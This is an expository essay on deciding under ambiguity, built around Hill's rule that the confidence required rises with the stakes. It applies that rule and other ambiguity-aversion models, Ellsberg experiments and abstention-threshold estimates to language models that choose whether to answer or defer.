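Hill uses a function *c* to represent the psychological discomfort of deciding without enough confidence. The more confidence the decision calls for, the greater the discomfort. Suppose that the agent in the table can send the question to a human reviewer for a fee of 5 points, and that *c* is 2 points at middle stakes and 30 at high stakes. At low stakes the agent is confident enough to answer. At middle stakes it isn't, but the discomfort is less than the fee, so it answers with its best estimate. At high stakes the discomfort is greater than the fee, so it sends the question to the reviewer.

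Economists usually explain deferral by the other person's better information. On that account, deferring is worthwhile if the expected result of the other person's choice, minus the fee, is better than the expected result of your own. Suppose the reviewer can tell whether the agent's answer is right and will submit it only if it is. With *p* = 0.8, using the reviewer is worth 0.8*s* before the fee and answering directly is worth 0.2*s*, so the agent should pay up to 0.6*s*.

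The two accounts make different predictions. If better information is the only reason to defer, an agent that would pay to delegate a $1 million bet should also pay at least a little to delegate a $10 bet on the same event. Hill's agent may be confident enough in its beliefs to decide the $10 bet itself, however cheap deferral is. It may also pay to defer to someone who knows no more than it does, just to avoid making an important decision on weak beliefs. Hill suggests that this could help explain why investors pay for active fund managers, whose performance doesn't seem to justify their fees. But investors who overestimate their managers' skill would also pay these fees, so the example doesn't favor his explanation over that one.

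Hill also sketches a model that combines the two motives. When the agent lacks the confidence it needs, the value of deferring is the value of the other person's information plus *c*(*D*(*A*)). When it has enough confidence, it decides for itself, as before. At low stakes, the agent in the example is sure that *p* is 0.8, so it answers on its own, even if a reviewer who would catch every error costs almost nothing. Being sure of a 20% chance of error is no reason to turn down such a check. A language model with a search tool would do better to weigh the value of searching at every level of confidence.

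### The Dutch book objection

A classic argument for assigning each event a single probability is that anyone who doesn't is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Hill's agent seems easy to exploit this way, since it may pay 80 cents per dollar for a small bet on an event but only 50 cents per dollar for a large one.

Hill replies that the argument depends on two assumptions that a rational agent can reject. The first is that the highest price at which you would buy a bet equals the lowest price at which you would sell it. Suppose you know only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. You might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million if the next ball is black, but sell the same bet only for $800,000 or more. You have no obvious obligation to name a price in between at which you would do both. The second assumption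 is that your price per dollar of winnings doesn't depend on the stakes. If the same bet paid only $1, you might buy it for much more than ten cents.

An agent that rejects both assumptions can still avoid sure losses. The agent in the table would buy bets on its answer being right for at most 80, 70 and 50 cents per dollar at low, middle and high stakes, and would sell them for at least 80, 88 and 95 cents. Nobody can profit by buying from it at one level of stakes and selling back at another, because it never pays more than 80 cents and never sells for less. More generally, since the sets are nested, at least one probability measure belongs to all of them. Under that measure, no bet the agent accepts has a negative expected value, so the bets cannot add up to a certain loss.

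Hill also proves a converse. Suppose an agent accepts sure gains, will combine bets with the same stakes, and accepts at lower stakes any price per dollar that it accepts at higher stakes. Then some confidence ranking and some *D* generate all its prices. If its prices per dollar must also be the same at all stakes, a single set generates them. The disagreement is therefore about whether prices may reasonably vary with the stakes, which Dutch books don't settle.

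A different kind of exploitation remains possible. In an example from Hill's 2016 paper, someone will pay $10 for a bet on an uncertain event, no matter what else is in their portfolio, but isn't sure about paying $10,000 for a thousand such bets. Hill finds this reasonable. Yet a seller who offered the bets one at a time could sell all thousand. The buyer would not face a certain loss, but would end up with a risk they would not have accepted all at once. Similarly, a chatbot might give the same doubtful medical answer to a million people, where the stakes of each reply may be modest but the total is enormous. To avoid this, the stakes would have to be assessed for the whole policy of answering such questions, which the definition of *D* does not guarantee.

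Some critics also argue that non-Bayesian theories lead to problems in sequences of decisions. Hill thinks the standard theory's failure to handle severe uncertainty outweighs any advantage it has there, though he does not try to refute these arguments in detail.

### Who decides what is at stake

Hill measures the stakes by the worst possible outcome. He says he chose this measure to have something concrete to analyze, and the alternatives he lists include the best outcome, the gap between the best and worst outcomes, and the probability that the outcome falls below some level.

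How stakes are defined can affect whether an agent answers. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −3 for an error. Adding 3 points to every score makes them 4, 3 and 0 and leaves the answering threshold at 0.75. But the worst outcome rises from −3 to 0, so the stakes are lower by Hill's 2013 measure, and his agent might answer on the new version after abstaining on the old one. If the stakes were the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the two versions would be equivalent.

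It also matters whether the stakes belong to each option or to the choice between them. In an example from Hill's 2016 paper, the agent must choose between pairs of these options, where the uncertain event has a best-estimate probability of 0.6:

| Option | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| F | 500 | 500 |
| G | 4,100 | −2,000 |
| H | 1,000 | 0 |

When G is an option, the agent could lose 2,000, so it uses a wide range of probabilities, from 0.4 to 0.8. At the bottom of this range, F is worth 500, G 440 and H 400, so the agent chooses F over G and G over H. When it chooses between F and H, it has nothing to lose, so it uses 0.6, at which H is worth 600, and chooses H over F. These choices form a cycle. Hill shows that the agent can avoid such cycles by assigning stakes to each option separately, as his 2013 rule does. A cycle can't arise when the only options are answering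 and abstaining, but one could when hedging and searching are also options.

Hill's deferral paper instead derives the stakes from the agent's behavior. One decision has higher stakes than another if the agent requires more confidence for it. This definition helps describe an agent but not instruct one, since it only recovers what the agent already treats as important. Someone who asks a chatbot for a film's release date may be settling a bet or drafting a contract, and the chatbot can't apply *D* properly unless it knows or guesses which.

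### Whether someone else can set *D*

Hill thinks *D* expresses values. In his example, Ann and Bob have the same confidence ranking and each consider a $1 billion bet on black from an urn they know nothing about. Ann allows for any probability from 0 to 1, while Bob uses only the range from 0.25 to 0.75 because he is more willing to rely on beliefs he isn't sure of. For public decisions, Hill therefore proposes that experts supply the confidence ranking and policy makers choose *D*. By analogy, a language model could supply the beliefs, and its user or a regulator could decide how much confidence each kind of decision requires.

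This would require the model to report ranges for *p* at several levels of confidence instead of a single figure, or at least to make comparisons such as "I am surer that A is more likely than not than that B has a probability below 0.3". Hill points out that such comparisons are easier to get from an expert than numerical degrees of confidence. It is an empirical question whether a language model's comparisons would be consistent enough to build a ranking from.

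A regulator would also need a common scale. *D* picks out sets from a particular confidence ranking, and Hill's theorem applies only to comparisons between agents with the same ranking. An instruction to use the third-widest range would mean different things for two models with different rankings. Statistical confidence levels would solve this where they exist. For example, Hill suggests 90% intervals when little is at stake and 99% intervals when a lot is. But a model's confidence about who won a prize does not come from a random sample, so there is no obvious 99% interval to use.

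*Deciding with Judgment* (2019), a paper on statistical decisions, describes a related parameter that is simpler to set. The decision maker starts with a default action and abandons it only if the data reject it at a chosen level, α. This procedure then does worse than the default with probability at most α. The decision maker always keeps the default at α = 0 and always follows the statistical estimate at α = 1. If abstaining is the default, α limits the chance that answering turns out worse than abstaining. But α is a single number, so whoever sets it would have to choose a new value for each level of stakes.

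Researchers can also change a model's caution by altering its activations, though not yet in isolation. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) reports a direction in a model's activations that is linked to high-stakes questions. Adding it while the model answered a low-stakes question about buying a laptop produced a reply that urged the user to consider their long-term financial goals. Subtracting it made replies to high-stakes questions more directive. The intervention changed the model's tone and apparent confidence as well as its caution. To set *D* in Hill's sense, it would have to change how much confidence the model requires without changing how sure the model is.

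### A test that raises the stakes

Risk aversion and a rising *D* can both make an agent more reluctant to answer as the stakes grow. Gambles with known chances can distinguish the two effects. If eight of the ten balls in an urn are black, every measure in the agent's confidence ranking assigns black a probability of 0.8, so it makes no difference which set of measures *D* selects.

The test would therefore pair uncertain questions on which a model's best estimate of *p* is about 0.8 with gambles that have a known 80% chance of winning. Both would have the same payoffs, +*s* and −3*s*, and the experimenter would raise *s* in steps. Repeating the procedure at other probabilities would locate the thresholds.

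| Type of agent | Questions answered as stakes rise | Known gambles accepted as stakes rise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, uses only *p* | Same number | Same number |
| Risk-averse, uses only *p* | Fewer | Fewer, to the same extent |
| Risk-neutral, with Hill's *D* | Fewer | Same number |
| Risk-averse, with Hill's *D* | Fewer | Fewer, but to a smaller extent |

The quantity to measure is the gap between the lowest best estimate at which the model answers and the lowest known chance at which it accepts a gamble. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the set of probabilities at middle stakes extends 0.1 below the best estimate. A risk-neutral agent then accepts any gamble with a known chance above 0.75 but answers only if its best estimate is above 0.85, a gap of 0.1. At low stakes there is no gap. An agent that used the same range of probabilities at all stakes would also have a gap,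 but the gap would not grow with the stakes.

Hill's theory also rules out some results. If an agent prefers a possible loss of $1,000 to a sure loss of $250, it must also prefer a possible loss of $50 on the same event to a sure loss of $12.50. The reverse does not follow, because the agent might be sure enough of its beliefs to risk $50 but not $1,000. So if a risk-neutral AI model answered a question at high stakes but abstained on it at low stakes, and its beliefs had not changed, its behavior would contradict the theory. A growing gap would not prove the theory, since some models of ambiguity aversion also allow attitudes to unknown chances to vary with the size of the payoffs.

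An experiment with people suggests that the results may be messier than the table shows. Bouchouicha, Martinsson and colleagues (2017, *Stake effects on ambiguity attitudes for gains and losses*) raised the stakes for both known and unknown chances. Higher stakes made people more averse to ambiguity when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely, which fits Hill's maxim. But they made people more ambiguity-seeking when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, which does not fit the cautious rule in his 2013 paper. An answer with an 80% chance of being right combines a likely gain with an unlikely loss, so testing only such questions could make the theory look more accurate than it is.

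With language models, the experimenter also has to choose how to describe the stakes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that leading models of the time were "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalties. A model that ignores stated penalties would show no change on either the questions or the gambles, and neither would a risk-neutral agent with a fixed threshold. Including some questions with no penalty would help to tell the two apart.

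Describing realistic consequences may have a stronger effect, but it could change more than the confidence the model requires to answer. *ContextAdapt* (2026) varied the stakes in scenarios about values such as honesty and confidentiality. The 12 models behaved appropriately 93.7% of the time at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. The difference was more than 20 percentage points in 43 of 144 combinations of model, value and domain, and in 5 of those 43 the model did worse at high stakes. A model might reason longer about a question when a life seems to depend on the answer, which could change *p* itself. The experimenter should therefore measure the model's best estimate again at each level of stakes and compare only questions for which it stays the same.

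## Ambiguity aversion and its parameters

Hill's cautiousness coefficient belongs to a literature that began with Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which described choices that many reasonable people make and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In the best-known example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You choose an urn and win a prize if you draw a red ball from it. Many people choose the urn with the known proportion, and they choose it again when the prize is for drawing a black ball instead.

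If you maximize expected utility and prefer to bet on red from the known urn, you must think red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. If you also prefer to bet on black from the known urn, you must think the same about black. But the two chances add up to 1, so no single probability fits both choices. Ellsberg nevertheless considered the choices deliberate and orderly.

Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg used "ambiguity" to mean a quality of the information behind a probability, such as its amount and reliability, that affects how much confidence you have in the estimate. This is confidence in Hill's sense. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 39 experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity averse.

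A quiz with a stated scoring rule presents a similar choice. Abstaining always earns 0, while answering is a bet, and the agent may know its chance of winning only roughly. An ambiguity-averse agent therefore abstains on some questions even though its best estimate of *p* is above the answering threshold. This assumes that the result of abstaining is known. If a patient who gets no answer from a chatbot might do something dangerous instead, the consequences of abstaining are uncertain too, and ambiguity aversion could favor answering.

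### Five theories and one quiz question

This example reuses the question about the Rosenblatt award, with a penalty of 1.5 points for a wrong answer, so *t* is 0.6. Utility equals points throughout, to keep risk aversion out of the example. Answering has an expected score of 2.5*p* − 1.5. The agent's 70% is again a rough guess, with 50% and 90% equally likely. Answering is worth −0.25 points at 50% and 0.75 at 90%. An agent that maximizes expected utility answers, because the average is 0.25. All five theories below would lead to the same choice if 70% were certain to be the right figure, but they differ when it is a rough guess.

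Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. It works like Hill's 2013 rule, but with a fixed set *C* of probability measures in place of *D*:

*V*(*f*) = min E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)], taken over all *p* in *C*.

If *C* runs from 50% to 90%, answering is worth −0.25 and the agent abstains. If the agent's range always extends 0.2 below its best estimate, anyone who knows only its best estimates and choices will infer a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.6.

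A weighted form also takes the best case into account:

*V*(*f*) = α × (lowest expected utility over *C*) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over *C*).

When α is 1, the rule is maxmin expected utility, and when α is 0, the agent considers only the best case. Here answering is worth 0.75 − α, so the agent answers if α is below 0.75.

The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, keeps all the possibilities and their probabilities. The agent gives each candidate measure *p* a weight μ(*p*), and applies a function φ to the expected utilities before averaging them:

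*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) φ(E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)]).

If φ is a straight line, this is expected utility. If φ flattens as it rises, the bad possibilities count for more than the good ones, just as a flattening *u* makes losses count for more than gains. With φ(*x*) = −exp(−γ*x*), γ measures ambiguity aversion. Answering is equivalent to a sure gain of 0.13 points at γ = 1 and a sure loss of 0.11 points at γ = 5. The agent switches from answering to abstaining when γ reaches about 2.4.

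Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini's variational preferences (2006) allow every probability measure, but add a cost *c* to those that the agent finds less plausible:

*V*(*f*) = min {E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)] + *c*(*p*)}, taken over all *p*.

Suppose the penalty is *k*(*p* − 0.7)², which is zero at the best estimate of 0.7 and rises on either side. At *k* = 10, the expected payoff plus the penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.575. Answering then has a value of 0.09, so the agent answers. At *k* = 5, departures from the best estimate carry a smaller penalty, and the minimum is at *p* = 0.45. Answering then has a value of −0.06, so the agent abstains. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside *C* and infinite outside it.

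Under Bewley's unanimity rule, the agent leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every measure in *C*. Answering is worse than abstaining at 50% and better at 90%, so the agent keeps the status quo. A chatbot that says nothing by default would abstain, but a student deciding whether to erase an answer would leave it there.

| Theory | What carries the aversion | Value of answering | Verdict on the rough 70% | Separates the amount of ambiguity from the attitude to it? |
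|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Nothing | 0.25 | Answer | Has neither |
| Maxmin expected utility | The set *C* | −0.25 | Abstain | No |
| α-weighted form | α | 0.75 − α | Answer if α < 0.75 | In part |
| Smooth model | Curvature of φ (here γ) | 0.13 at γ = 1, −0.11 at γ = 5 | Answer if γ is below about 2.4 | Yes |
| Variational preferences | Cost function *c* (here *k*) | 0.25 − 1.56/*k* | Answer if *k* > 6.25 | No |
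| Bewley's rule | The set *C*, with the status quo | From −0.25 to 0.75 | Keep the status quo | No |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to set or audit an agent's caution. A maxmin agent with a wide set may have little evidence, or it may have plenty and be very cautious. The smooth model separates evidence from caution by using μ to describe what the agent knows about *p* and φ to describe how much it dislikes not knowing more. Hill's model separates them with the confidence ranking and *D*. An earlier psychological model by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, which Vansteenberghe (2026) presents in *Quantitative methods in finance*, also has one parameter for the amount of ambiguity and another for the attitude toward it.

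The α-weighted form also appears to separate the amount of ambiguity, *C*, from the attitude toward it, α, but the two can be hard to tell apart from choices. An agent with a range of 50% to 90% and an α of 0.75 treats the answer like a bet with a known 60% chance of winning. So does an agent with a range of 60% to 80% and an α of 1. Both also treat a bet that the answer is wrong as having a 20% chance of winning.

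### Measuring the attitude without knowing the beliefs

Ambiguity aversion is easy to detect with urns because symmetry suggests that red and black are equally likely, but quiz questions have no such symmetry. An agent that declines to bet on an answer may be averse to ambiguity or may think the answer is wrong. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) developed a way to separate these explanations without first measuring the agent's beliefs.

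Their method uses matching probabilities. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between winning a prize if a particular event happens and winning the same prize with a known probability, then varies that probability until the agent is indifferent. The probability at that point is the event's matching probability. Because the prize is the same in both options, the agent's attitude to money doesn't affect the matching probability.

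Now take three events of which exactly one must be true, such as three candidates for an award. Measure the matching probability of each candidate, and of each pair of candidates. Let *m*ₛ be the average for the three single candidates and *m*_c the average for the three pairs. Whatever an expected-utility maximizer believes, its probabilities for the single candidates add up to 1 and those for the pairs add up to 2, so *m*ₛ is 1/3 and *m*_c is 2/3. The two indices measure departures from these values:

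- aversion: *b* = 1 − *m*ₛ − *m*_c
- insensitivity: *a* = 3 × [1/3 − (*m*_c − *m*ₛ)]

The aversion index is positive if the agent undervalues uncertain bets overall. The insensitivity index is positive if the agent's valuations change too little between less likely and more likely events, as if it treated every event as closer to fifty-fifty. In many theories, this index measures how much ambiguity the agent perceives.

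The table shows two invented agents. Both think the first candidate has a 70% chance of being the winner, the second 20% and the third 10%.

| Bet pays if the winner is | Best estimate | Agent Q's matching probability | Agent R's matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Second candidate | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Third candidate | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| First or second | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
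| First or third | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Second or third | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Aversion index *b* | | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Insensitivity index *a* | | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both agents follow the α-weighted form. Q's range for the first candidate runs from 0.56 to 0.76, and its α is 0.75. R has a narrower range, from 0.63 to 0.73, but an α of 1. With ranges of this kind, *a* is the amount of ambiguity and *b* equals *a* × (2α − 1), so α can be calculated from the two indices. All six bets are needed to show that Q perceives more ambiguity and R dislikes it more. Bets on the first candidate and on its two rivals together are not enough, because the two matching probabilities add up to 0.90 for both agents.

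These agents answer only if the matching probability exceeds the answering threshold *t*. When *t* is 0.62, R names the first candidate and Q abstains, although both give that candidate a 70% chance.

The two indices can also respond differently to circumstances. Baillon and colleagues found that people under time pressure became more insensitive but no more averse. *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) later extended the approach to other sets of events in which the unknown beliefs cancel out. Its improved indices are valid under all the popular theories of ambiguity.

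A language model could go through the same procedure if its choices are orderly enough to have a point of indifference. As the known chance of winning rises, it should switch only once, from the uncertain bet to the known one. The indices would mean little for a model that switches back and forth. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check using gambles whose odds were known. They raised the chance of winning in steps of five percentage points and penalized models that switched back and forth. Models that reasoned before answering did better than others on a set of consistency tests that included this check.

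### A pessimistic learning agent

In the theories so far, the set of probabilities is given. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that builds the set from experience, with a single parameter, β, controlling the set's size. The agent is an idealized reinforcement learner, so it acts, observes the results and tries to collect reward. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe.

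The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a hypothesis about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each one a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across the selected world-models is highest. This is maxmin expected utility with β determining *C*.

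Suppose five world-models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. With β = 0.9 the agent considers the top three, and with β = 0.98 it considers the top four. A familiar routine earns 0.5 in all five models. An untried shortcut earns 0.9 in the first three and 0 in the fourth, where it breaks something. The agent takes the shortcut at β = 0.9 and keeps to the routine at β = 0.98. Unlike Hill's *D*, β does not vary with the stakes.

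A pessimist of this kind would learn little by itself because it avoids anything new, so it also learns by deferring to a mentor. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behavior, each according to its current probabilities. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. The agent defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its worst-case value is zero. In the example at β = 0.98, suppose the mentor would earn 0.8 in the world drawn, and the random amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The mentor's reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by 0.3, so the agent defers with a probability of 15%.

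Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls toward zero. Pessimism doesn't ruin the agent's performance in the long run because the world-models that stay in the set come to predict accurately what will happen. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses from the start.

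Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Take any such event *E* that the agent's world-models are rich enough to detect. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*(*E*).

Here *w*(*E*) is the initial probability of the hypothesis that the world works as it actually does until *E* happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until *E* happens, no evidence can favor the truth over this hypothesis. If β is high enough to keep the hypothesis in the set, any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds an action with a better worst case or defers.

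The designers don't need to describe *E* or even think of it. But the bound may require a β very close to 1. If *w*(*E*) is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor make all the decisions for an initial period, which would raise the probability of the true world-model and so strengthen the bound.

The guarantee also applies whether or not *E* is bad, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is just as unlikely to be the first to do something new and useful. It does not rule out harm by the mentor, who may cause *E* while acting for the agent. β does not control how closely the agent imitates the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns twice as much. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

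The agent shows what is possible in principle, but it can't run as it stands because the calculations are intractable for any rich collection of world-models. The performance results hold only in the limit and don't establish how long the agent will keep deferring.

### Ellsberg tests on language models

Tak and colleagues gave Ellsberg's choice to small open language models: Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, and two versions of Olmo3-7B, one of which reasons before it answers. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other had 50 balls in an unspecified ratio of red to black. A red ball won a prize ($30 in the sample prompt), and a black ball won nothing. The researchers varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options.

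Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. The non-reasoning version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral, but only because it mostly followed the order in which the urns appeared. The preference for the known urn is particularly surprising in the smaller Qwen3, which came close to maximizing its expected winnings when it reasoned first and the chances were explicit.

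Only red ever won, however, so an expected-utility maximizer who suspected that the unknown urn was mostly black would make the same choice. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Behavioral Economics of AI* by asking about both colors. They tested larger but older models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. In all 100 runs, each model chose the known urn both when red won and when black won. This was the only one of six preference questions on which all four models gave the typical human answer in every run.

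A rate of 100% shows that a preference is consistent, but not how strong it is. An agent that maximizes expected utility and thinks both colors equally likely is indifferent between the urns. Bini and colleagues' prompt offered no way to express indifference, so a trivial tendency to break ties in favor of the known urn could have produced the whole result. Making the known urn slightly worse, in steps, would show how much worse it can get before the preference disappears. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve took this approach with people in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, looking for the point at which participants became indifferent. Rates near 100% also make it hard to detect whether aversion rises with the prize, as Hill's maxim would suggest.

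The models may also have been repeating their training data. Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and articles, usually with the remark that people prefer the urn whose mix is known. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, give the same warning about another classic problem and note that they can't check whether it was in a model's training data.

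A result from Bini and colleagues makes repetition more plausible. They gave models a summary of well-known findings about human biases, hoping to reduce those biases. On the risk questions that the summary covered, the share of rational answers fell by 29 percentage points. Ellsberg's questions were not among them, but the result shows that a description of what people do can make a model more likely to do the same.

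All four large models avoided the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a more general one that includes it. This is evidence that they don't simply copy human choices, but they could still be repeating textbook judgments. Textbooks call the conjunction fallacy an error, while many present Ellsberg's choices as reasonable. A model that had absorbed those judgments would avoid the fallacy and still choose the known urn.

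One way to test whether a model has its own aversion to ambiguity is to change what it believes people do. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses this design for bets on a coin toss, telling some models that most people had turned down bets with possible losses and others that most people had accepted them. In a version with urns, a model with its own aversion to ambiguity should keep choosing the urn with known odds after reading that most people prefer the one with unknown odds. Measuring matching probabilities for ordinary quiz questions would be an even better test, because no textbook gives the expected choices.

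None of these studies shows how the leading models of late 2026 treat ambiguity. Chandramouli and Gernand tested somewhat newer models than Bini and colleagues did, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of their four scenarios gave the chance of success as a range from 10% to 50%. But at the middle of that range the gamble was worth slightly less than the safe option, so choosing the safe option would not show ambiguity aversion.

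### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

If ambiguity aversion is an error, building it into an AI system would make the system worse. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that it is an error, and that people who choose the urn with known odds are misapplying a rule of thumb. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet with unknown odds often knows more than you do, so it is wise to be suspicious. People carry this habit into the experiment, where nobody is trying to cheat them.

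Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that agents who treat these choices as rational will behave absurdly when they receive information. To illustrate this, consider another of Ellsberg's urns, which contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on "black or yellow" has a known 2/3 chance of winning. A bet on "red or yellow" has a chance somewhere between 1/3 and 1. With a prize of $90, the worst-case expected values are $60 and $30, so a maxmin agent chooses "black or yellow".

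Now someone draws a ball and offers to tell the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, "black or yellow" wins only if the ball is black, which has a chance between 0 and 2/3, and "red or yellow" wins only if it is red, which has a chance between 1/3 and 1. The agent would then prefer "red or yellow". If it can switch freely, accepting the offer leaves it with the equivalent of a bet on "red or yellow" from the start, which it valued at only $30. An agent that foresees this would pay up to $30 not to hear the information. A language model with such preferences might turn down a free search.

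Marciano Siniscalchi replied that such an agent need not be confused. It knows it will want to switch, and it avoids the information to hold itself to the plan it prefers now, much as people avoid temptations. Other theorists drop the assumption that the agent must reconsider from scratch after each piece of news. An agent that carries out its original plan keeps the bet on "black or yellow" and has no reason to avoid the information. Keeping to a plan may be easier for a machine than for a person, since a developer can fix the machine's policy in advance.

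Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler challenged the standard of rationality that makes ambiguity aversion look irrational. They argue that when an agent has no evidence for a precise probability, admitting ignorance can be more reasonable than picking an arbitrary probability and acting on it consistently. Hill rejects the Bayesian advice about the two patients for a similar reason.

Howard Raiffa raised an older objection in 1961 that is harder to answer. You can remove the ambiguity from a bet on the unknown urn by flipping a fair coin to choose between red and black. Your chance of winning is then exactly one half, whatever the urn contains. The same method works on a quiz question if you are sure that one of two answers is right.

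Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people see this. Their known urn had 49 white and 51 red balls, and only white won. The other urn had 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Subjects had to say in advance which color they would bet on after each possible result of two draws from the unknown urn, with each ball returned after it was drawn. The draws could serve as Raiffa's coin, because green followed by yellow is as likely as yellow followed by green. Betting on green after the first result and yellow after the second wins half the time on average, whatever the urn contains. Betting on white after either result wins only 49% of the time.

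Even so, 18 of the 27 subjects chose plans that were worse than some alternative for every possible mix of balls, apart from ties when all the balls are the same color. None of the five theories above allows this. The experiment is small, but the share is close to the share of subjects who are ambiguity-averse in ordinary Ellsberg experiments. Most of the subjects who bet on white after mixed draws also said they would have done so without any draws. These results support Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that the choices come from a rule of thumb. A language model trained on human writing could therefore pick up the habit without having any of the preferences the theories describe.

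Expected utility may also describe people better than Ellsberg's urn examples suggest. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) found that expected utility fit people's choices as well when the chances were unknown as when they were known. But the fit varied considerably from person to person, and other theories added more to the explanation when the chances were unknown.

Ambiguity aversion may make Cohen and Hutter's agent pass up expected reward, but it also lets the designers limit the probability of harms that they could not have described. This case for building ambiguity aversion into an AI system holds whether or not Ellsberg's subjects were rational.

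## Estimating a model's own threshold from what it answers

Even without a scoring rule, a language model has to decide when to answer, and its choices imply a confidence threshold. Researchers can estimate this threshold by adapting a procedure from psychological studies of human memory, in which people first answer every question and then may withhold answers in a second round. Researchers must measure the model's confidence in the first round, when it can't abstain. Otherwise, the option to abstain takes some of the probability that would have gone to the answers, so the confidence measure is already affected by the decision it is meant to explain.

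Kumaran and colleagues used this procedure on 1,000 SimpleQA questions converted to multiple choice. For example, the options for a question about the Rosenblatt award were Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and Golden Gate. In the first round, the model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. They used another 1,000 questions to correct these probabilities for overconfidence, dividing the model's raw scores by the constant that brought the probabilities closest to its actual accuracy. In the second round, a fifth option let the model abstain.

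They then fitted a logistic curve to the choices in the second round:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁*p* + β₂*d*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the corrected probability from the first round. The difficulty score *d* is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs, with the options shuffled, that got the question right. The implicit threshold is the value of *p* at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain, and the policy temperature τ measures how gradual the change is:

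*t* = −(β₀ + β₂*d*)/β₁ and τ = 1/|β₁|.

For a given difficulty, the curve simplifies to P(abstain) = σ((*t* − *p*)/τ). As τ approaches zero, the curve approaches a step at *t*. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the fit gave β₀ = 3.017, β₁ = −4.510 and β₂ = 0.041. At the average difficulty score of 0.65, *t* is 3.044/4.510, or 67.5%, and τ is 1/4.510, or 22 percentage points.

### Thresholds of four models

GPT-4o picked the right option for 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them, and 69.1% of the answers it gave were right. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's implicit threshold at about 77% and its policy temperature at 20 points. With these values, the formula gives an abstention rate of 73% when *p* is 57%, 59% when *p* is 70%, and 27% when *p* is 97%.

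| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstention rate when it could abstain | Implicit threshold | Policy temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 77% | 20 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68% | 82% | 74% | 18 points |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 66% | 44% | 68% | 22 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 38% | 18 points |

Newer models have superseded all four, so the table is more useful for judging the method than for describing current systems. The range would have been wider with Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers left out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

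DeepSeek abstained far more than GPT-4o, although you would expect it to abstain less because it was a little more accurate and had a slightly lower threshold. Its confidence scale may explain this. On the test questions, DeepSeek's corrected probabilities were still off by about 11 points on average, compared with 4 for GPT-4o.

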